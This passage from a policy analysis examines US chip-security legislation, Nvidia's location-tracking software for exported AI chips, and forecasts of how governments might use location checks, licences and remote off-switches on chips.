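| What they must verify | The chip's location | Whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same, as far as Commerce's own recommendations support it |
| What companies must report | Credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Any failure to confirm that a chip has not gone astray, after time for checks and repairs | The same, but Commerce may leave this duty out |
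| Further mechanisms | Study within one year; Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Study within two years; Commerce may require them | Same as March |

The change in the reporting duty partly makes up for the delays. Under the original text, an exporter had to report only if it learned something was wrong, so a company that asked no questions had little to report. The committee's version would make it a reason to report if a chip stopped responding.

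Huizenga's June text also gave officials more ways to verify a chip. It lists on-site audits, written assurances from a trusted company that keeps control of the chips, and timed signals to a server. Commerce could choose different methods for different regions and companies. A "location check" under this law might therefore be an in-person inspection, and the text does not direct Commerce to require any physical change to the hardware.

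The June text also contains the kill-switch clause, but the clause only prevents anyone from reading the act as an instruction to require a kill switch. It does not forbid one. The study of further mechanisms can still cover any method that the secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, and another clause preserves Commerce's existing powers under export law. An official who wanted a shutdown feature could argue that these provisions leave room for one. Still, the bill has moved a long way from Foster's original plan. The kill-switch clause would help Nvidia's lawyers in court, and the broad reference to foreign policy objectives has gone.

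### How Nvidia came to require tracking

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips' performance across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software works out locations from server data and the delay in messages.

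Customers had ordinary reasons to use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool. Chuan Li, chief scientific officer of the cloud company Lambda, told Converge Digest that its alerts caught failures and early warning signs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) lists three benefits that Nvidia was advertising in May 2026, none of which involves export officials: seeing all of one's chips in one place, monitoring their health, and using cryptography to check that nobody had tampered with them.

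In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, Nvidia's trade group, opposed compulsory tracking, calling the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". On 12 November Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's own staff had been much more confident in private. They "never put anything in writing", he said, but their reaction to the technical safeguards was "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster was recalling private conversations that helped his case for the bill, but his account is easy to believe because Nvidia had by then been offering software with a location feature for almost a year.

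On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers", foreign companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. It now described the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits". Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, a small fraction of those Nvidia had sold.

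This is an expansion to a new purpose and a new agency. Within a year, a tool for a customer's own maintenance had become a way to satisfy government auditors, who want an inventory of chips with their locations. But Nvidia announced the change publicly, and BIS is not yet known to have used the software in an audit. The announcement also does not give BIS a direct connection to anyone's chips. The customer verifies the products and presumably shows the results to the auditors.

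The requirement also weakens the distinction Reber drew in 2025, when he defended monitoring software as something customers chose to use. These customers can now refuse only by giving up new Nvidia chips or whatever else the company makes conditional on installation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed an earlier report that cloud providers there had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. If that is right, Nvidia was already making tracking a condition of business before its November announcement.

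No law or published order required the new policy, but Nvidia had good reason to please Washington. On 16 November the Commerce Department had announced rules against Chinese companies using restricted chips remotely. The rules also require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's board had reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 23 November after hearing from senior government officials, and that an investigation continued into reports that foreign intelligence had targeted him. Huang was due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee three days after the Fleet Intelligence announcement.

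Some customers may welcome the software for similar reasons. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would install it if promising to do so helped customers get approval for chips. He also worried that the new export rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". If BIS comes to expect Fleet Intelligence in licence applications, buyers in those five countries will in practice have to install it, whether or not Congress acts.

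### What tracking would and would not catch

No one in the debate still denies that chips are being smuggled into China. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia chips were reaching China illegally. In March, prosecutors announced a case against three people who allegedly plotted to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. That is more than $280,000 each, so the "chips" were probably whole servers.

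Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every exported chip tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to". The representatives' bill might not achieve that, because Commerce could rely on audits alone. The people accused in the Super Micro case allegedly used hair dryers to move labels onto dummy servers. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" inspections, which would give a dishonest owner time to prepare. Commerce could require surprise visits in its rules, but the bill does not oblige it to. Requiring timed signals as well would help.

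Even a perfect location check would miss two of the problems that senators raised. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, complained in his opening statement that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips would pass the check because they are where their owners say they are. Scott also mentioned chips diverted to Chinese-owned companies, but signal delay would not reveal a change of user within the same country.

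Another gap is that the June text exempts chips bought inside the United States. A smuggler who buys there and never applies for an export licence could therefore ship chips that have no tracking. Nvidia might put the same firmware on every chip to save trouble, but the law would not require it to.

Security critics worry more about the data a tracking system would collect. Commerce could keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. Foreign spies would want that record, much as Salt Typhoon's hackers wanted to know whom American police were wiretapping. Huizenga's text directs officials to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when they develop further mechanisms, which is sensible but does not make a database safe. Rehman, by contrast, wants to make the record compulsory because it could later help governments verify an international treaty on AI. Both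 sides have a point, because a complete record would be more useful to inspectors but also more valuable to steal.

The industry also fears losing foreign customers to suppliers without tracking. Supporters reply that tracking could allow looser export controls elsewhere, and the bill asks Commerce to consider more flexible rules for countries that use tracked chips. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and enough untracked foreign chips were on the market, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. China's reaction to the H20 suggests that some buyers will distrust American chips whatever the law requires. Others, such as Rudometkin's customers, mainly want their orders approved.

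Government costs are unlikely to decide the matter. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would cost BIS about $12 million through 2031, for the equivalent of ten full-time staff. That is cheap, but ten staff is a very small team to follow up on every chip that fails to respond.

### The defence bill in December 2026

The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 4 December 2026. Over the summer, supporters had tried to attach it and two other measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The other, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. In July, Beijing denounced all three as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip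 curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, reported on 3 December that Scott had signalled his support for the first time. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the bill, and Scott's was the last approval they needed, according to Faisal. The leaders expected to release the combined text within days. Both chambers would then have to pass it and the president sign it.

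Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the three measures have a good chance of becoming law. But in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's bill. Until the leaders publish the text, it will be unclear whether it still includes the kill-switch clause and whether it requires companies to report chips they cannot account for.

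If the president signs the bill in December 2026 with the deadlines from Huizenga's June text, Commerce will have until December 2027 to require the first mechanisms. Any stronger ones might not become compulsory until late 2030.

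## Which AI chip controls governments would probably use

Governments will probably start using location checks on AI chips soon after the checks become common, and then want them to do more than report location. A government that could switch off another country's chips would probably not do so outside a war or similar emergency. Both forecasts are based on older cases that only partly resemble AI chips.

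The table gives rough judgements of how likely governments are to use each control in the first ten years after it reaches a large share of exported chips. Licences and off-switches may never reach that share. "Very likely" means a chance above 90%, "likely" 60% to 90%, "possible" 30% to 60%, "unlikely" 10% to 30%, and "very unlikely" below 10%. For the two off-switches, "use" means stopping a large group of chips at once.

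| Control | Declared use | Expansion | Informal use | Formally idle | Closest past case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Very likely | Likely | Likely | Very unlikely | Phone location |
| Offline licence | Likely | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | Approved Starlink terminals in Ukraine |
| Off-switch held by one government | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | F-35 parts and data |
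| Off-switch that several governments must agree to use | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Very likely | SWIFT |

### Location checks

The best sign that location checks will be used is Nvidia's decision to make foreign cloud companies run its tracking software. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date, and *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will also keep checking customers' sites in person. A location check costs the government little, takes no computing power away from honest owners, and still works after people learn about it.

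The closest past case to checking a chip's location is phone tracking. Thousands of police officers want to know where a suspect's phone has been, but few people outside export control care which country a chip is in. Voltgrid News reports an estimate from the research centre CSET that checks can place a chip to within about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to identify a building in a city.

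Location checks are more likely to expand because they don't show who is using a chip, which is what officials most want to know. As CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* points out, a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. Washington's November 2026 rules already restrict who may use some chips remotely. Once officials confirm that a chip is in the right place, they will want the customer's name, and perhaps a record of the work done on the chip.

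Supporting a treaty could be another new purpose for chip controls. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists chip tracking among the preparations for an agreement to limit AI, and Rehman wants Commerce to keep location records partly for that reason. This would expand how the controls are used even if every government involved approved.

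Chip tracking seems likely to gain at least one more purpose within ten years, since Nvidia's software has already gone from maintenance to export audits within a year. But there are good reasons to doubt that it will spread as far as phone tracking did. The best is that officials may barely look at the data. Only three Australian health authorities ever looked at COVIDSafe's central store, and the Commerce Department expects to have about ten staff for the whole chip-tracking programme. Lawmakers have also dropped the broadest purpose clause from the Chip Security Act.

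### Offline licences

Ukraine's list of approved Starlink terminals worked much like a licence, since nobody had to decide to cut off a particular Russian unit. A regulator who distrusted a chip owner could likewise let the chip's licence expire by not signing a renewal, which is an easier decision than ordering a shutdown.

The comparison is too favourable in one respect. Ukraine's army wanted the list because it hurt the enemy, and officials could add a missing terminal within a day or so. Chip owners would get no such benefit, and a mistaken refusal could stop an entire data centre. Intel On Demand, which Ansari mentions as similar to offline licensing, is a commercial precedent, but its customers pay to unlock extra features, while a government licence could take away nearly all of a chip's performance.

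Licences would probably expand more easily than location checks because every renewal is a chance to add a condition. Castro points out in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI* that under the CNAS proposal, owners who refused to report how they used their chips could lose their renewals. A regulator could also use licences informally, by delaying an unpopular customer's renewal without refusing it.

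### A mass shutdown by one government

A government could also use a licensing system to switch off chips en masse by refusing all their licences, unless the system's rules or key holders prevent it. But switching off a whole country's chips would harm the government far more than refusing a single licence, because every other foreign buyer would see that its own chips could be next.

American support for the F-35 is the closest past case to AI chip controls, since withholding it from one ally would put off other buyers too. But losing that support would take months to have much effect, which leaves time to negotiate. Chips with weekly licences would stop working within about a week if the licences weren't renewed, so a president who wanted quick results might be more tempted to cut them off.

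Recent American decisions are the best reason to doubt that a shutdown would be rare. Neither the June 2026 order to Anthropic nor the October slowdown of Ukraine's Starshield service followed a grave crisis. But Anthropic's customers still had its older models, and Ukraine's connections still worked below a certain speed. The two cases suggest that governments will slow chips or delay one company's licences more readily than shut down a whole country's chips.

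A crisis might also make a shutdown less likely, just as the Gulf War led the Pentagon to suspend the deliberate error in civilian GPS. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would probably want its allies' data centres to keep running, especially those that serve American companies. But Kellerman thinks that in wartime the government could plausibly order companies to remotely disable chips in enemy hands. Many of those chips would be older models that can't be disabled remotely.

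Most of the 10% to 30% chance in the table therefore comes from the possibility of war with the country that has the chips. The chance of a mass shutdown in an allied country over ten years is probably below 5%.

### When buyers are already leaving

A government has less reason to save a control that is losing its value anyway. The timing model from Axelrod and Iliev shows how large this effect could be. In the earlier example, the discount factor *w* was 0.9, and the control's chance of surviving the year was 0.30 if used (*S*) and 0.9 if not used (*P*). The holder used the control when the gain exceeded about 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1.

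Suppose buyers are now replacing American chips whatever Washington does, so that *P* falls to 0.5. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for chips. The threshold becomes

*T* = *wV*(*P* − *S*) = 0.9 × 0.2 × *V* = 0.18*V*

where *V* is the value of having a working control. Putting this into the model's formula for *V* gives

0.09*T*² − 0.73*T* + 0.09 = 0

The solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.13. The holder would then act in about 87% of the years in which the control still worked, up from 56%.

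The threshold falls because the holder now gives up much less by using the control. Using it previously cut its chance of surviving the year from 90% to 30%, but now cuts that chance only from 50% to 30%. Substitution can therefore encourage earlier use, even though it makes a control less useful in the long run.

A shutdown may also lower *S*, because buyers who were already leaving would leave faster. If *S* falls in the same proportion as *P*, to about 0.17, the threshold is about 0.18, still far below 0.44.

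The harm to the holder from using the control matters more. If each use sets the holder back 0.8 on the same scale, the fall in *P* lowers the threshold only from about 0.84 to about 0.81. Substitution therefore mainly encourages measures that do the holder little harm, such as refusing licences to suspected smugglers. It barely changes the case for a mass shutdown, as long as a shutdown would still do the holder that much harm.

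The effect could also reinforce itself. Kellerman expects American leverage over chips to fade if China develops good alternatives. Buyers who expect Washington to act before that happens have a reason to switch sooner, which gives Washington a reason to act even sooner.

### Smuggled chips and chips sold to allies

A government has little to lose by switching off smuggled chips, because their users are not lawful customers. If it had a reliable switch, it would probably use it routinely on such chips, just as somebody disabled the tractors stolen from Melitopol. But it would be hard to know which chips are smuggled. CSIS notes that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that does not respond may be idle in an honest owner's data centre.

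Chips can also end up with the wrong company without obvious smuggling. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that allegedly diverted chips to China. Suppliers did not need an export licence to sell it billions of dollars' worth of chips, because it was formally a Singaporean company. A regulator would probably have signed its first operating licences too. But operating licences, unlike a location check, would have let the regulator stop the chips after learning more about their owner.

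Allies have more to fear from an off switch than smugglers do, because allies buy chips lawfully, while smugglers can look for chips without a switch. CSIS reports that Portugal and Switzerland have also reconsidered buying the F-35, partly because they worry about American control. A government that wanted something from an ally would probably not need to shut down the ally's chips. It could hint that renewals might take longer, and the ally would have trouble proving that the delay was deliberate.

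### Whether rivals would trust a shared switch

Each party to an agreement to limit AI development would have to believe that the others are willing to use the off-switch against a country that breaks the agreement, and that they won't use it otherwise. Rules that make one of these easier to believe tend to make the other harder to believe.

If a shutdown requires every party's consent, no country can have its chips shut down against its will, but a country that breaks the agreement can veto its own punishment. If any single party can shut down the chips, violators risk losing the use of them, but so do countries that are only in a trade dispute. A majority vote that excludes the accused country is a compromise, though a country with few allies would not trust it.

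SWIFT is the closest past case because several governments had to cooperate to use it. The United States wanted SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks, and it did so in 2012 after the European Union ordered it to. But those governments were allies, and Iran had no vote. In an AI agreement, the accused country would probably hold one of the keys. None of the 19 controls compared earlier had rival governments as joint key holders, so the forecast for this design is based almost entirely on reasoning rather than past cases.

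The engineering is also at an early stage. Ansari rates joint control of training runs as speculative, the lowest of his four grades. Designers would have to decide how to choose the key holders and what happens when one of them does not reply.

Another solution is for chips to enforce fixed rules automatically. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes using the chip's own security hardware as a trusted third party, with an open-source design that every government can audit. This is appealing because, as the paper acknowledges, it is extremely hard to create an institution that all major powers would trust. The chip could stop a computation that exceeds an agreed size without a vote. But fixed rules would not cover violations that nobody had foreseen, and if the parties can update the rules, they have to agree on who approves the updates.

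Regular tests could help convince the parties that the switch works. The parties could stop a few chips in each country on an agreed date, much as American inspectors can ask satellite companies to show that they could obey an order. The tests would not show that a government would be willing to use the switch in a real dispute.

An agreement might not need an off-switch in the chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Seven included a registry of chip locations, four included kill switches, and three included offline licences. The system that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient keeps every chip in a monitored data centre, where the operator can cut the power from a single point. Scher and Thiergart similarly argue that physical inspections can often replace technology that is not ready.

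A lock in the chip has a clear advantage over a power switch because it would still work if a government expelled the inspectors. That government could keep the electricity on, but its chip licences would run out. This would reassure other governments, but the country with the chips might refuse to join because its data centres would depend on rivals to sign new licences.

Neither kind of switch can solve the problem of hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a survey that located data centres holding only about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. Almost any chip that a government hides when it joins will be too old to have a lock.

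### Safeguards with support from past cases

The best-supported safeguard is to make a control technically unable to collect extra data. The support comes from the contrast between Luca and the Corona-Warn-App. A location check can be limited this way if the chip sends only a signed random number, and Scher and Thiergart note that such a check could reveal just the chip's general location. Nvidia's software does not have this limit, since it also monitors how chips perform. Huizenga's text lets Commerce collect users' names from companies, so a limit on the chip alone would not be enough.

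Narrow targeting also has support, but it probably increases the number of times a control is used while reducing the harm from each use. The lists of approved Starlink terminals and Mythos users spared many people who had done nothing wrong, but they also made the restrictions easier to keep in place because fewer people had reason to complain.

Pausing the court's order during appeals worked in the EchoStar case, where no customer lost a recorder during the pause. Appeals without a pause have been less useful. Commerce withdrew the June order before any court ruled on it, and Apple waited well over a year for a tribunal to confirm that the company had received a notice. An owner of AI chips would need its licences to continue during an appeal, except perhaps when the chips were clearly stolen. Huizenga's text offers owners little help, because it adopts a provision of export law that exempts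 most Commerce decisions from the usual statute on court review of agencies.

### Safeguards that rest mostly on reasoning

It is less clear who should hold the keys. Companies can refuse improper requests, but Planet did not refuse, and nobody has taken responsibility for slowing Starshield. McGuire argues that the Megaspeed affair shows the risks of leaving export enforcement to private companies. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept getting chips from other Nvidia customers. Giving the keys to a regulator would make one office accountable, but that office could use them for purposes the companies would have resisted. Sharing the keys among governments might prevent that, but no past case shows that it would.

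A default-open control suits chips sold to allies because it protects honest buyers by giving them a way to escape it, as the Yutong buses showed. Smugglers could escape it in the same way, so a default-locked control is better for chips that are likely to be stolen or smuggled.

Public reports, such as the yearly wiretap counts, let outsiders see when officials use a power more often, but they have not clearly led officials to use their powers less. Huizenga's text requires Commerce to report to Congress on the tracking mechanisms, but not on how often officials consult the records. It also adopts export law's confidentiality rules, so much of what companies submit would stay secret.

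Expiry dates often fail to end government powers when renewal is easy. An American national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents kept renewing the 2001 declaration, so President Trump could still use it in 2017. Singapore and Australia did dismantle their contact-tracing systems, but mainly because the pandemic had eased. Manufacturers could instead build chips to ignore their locks after, say, five years, with no way to renew them. Governments would find this much harder to get around than a date in a statute, but it is untested, and many owners would have replaced their chips by then.

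### Whether to build the controls at all

Some critics think no set of safeguards would be enough. Castro points out that American officials object to possible Chinese control over port cranes and connected cars, and says they would be outraged if a foreign government put an off-switch in products used in the United States. He also argues that the controls would give customers nothing in return. CSIS warns that buyers in Europe, Asia and the Middle East may turn to suppliers that can present themselves as neutral. It would rather give export officials more investigators and encourage voluntary checks. The decision to build new GPS satellites without the deliberate-error feature supports the critics, because a promise not to use the feature had failed to reassure civilians.

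Supporters reply that buyers would also be worse off without location checks. CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues that officials without these checks must choose between broad export restrictions, which increase demand for Chinese chips, and looser rules, which allow more smuggling. A draft bill from the U.S. House of Representatives similarly states that chip security could allow larger and faster shipments to American partners.

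That reply is reasonable for location checks, but officials have more choices than it implies. For example, more investigators would help under any rules. Tracking also does not guarantee looser restrictions, because Huizenga's text only calls for Commerce to recommend them. Some buyers, including those in Malaysia, would probably accept tracking anyway.

The reply is much weaker as a defence of off-switches. Location checks and inspections would already catch some of the smuggling, so an off-switch would have to stop enough of the rest to justify losing customers. Neither Castro nor the CAIS Action Fund estimates how much more smuggling an off-switch would stop or how many customers it would drive away.
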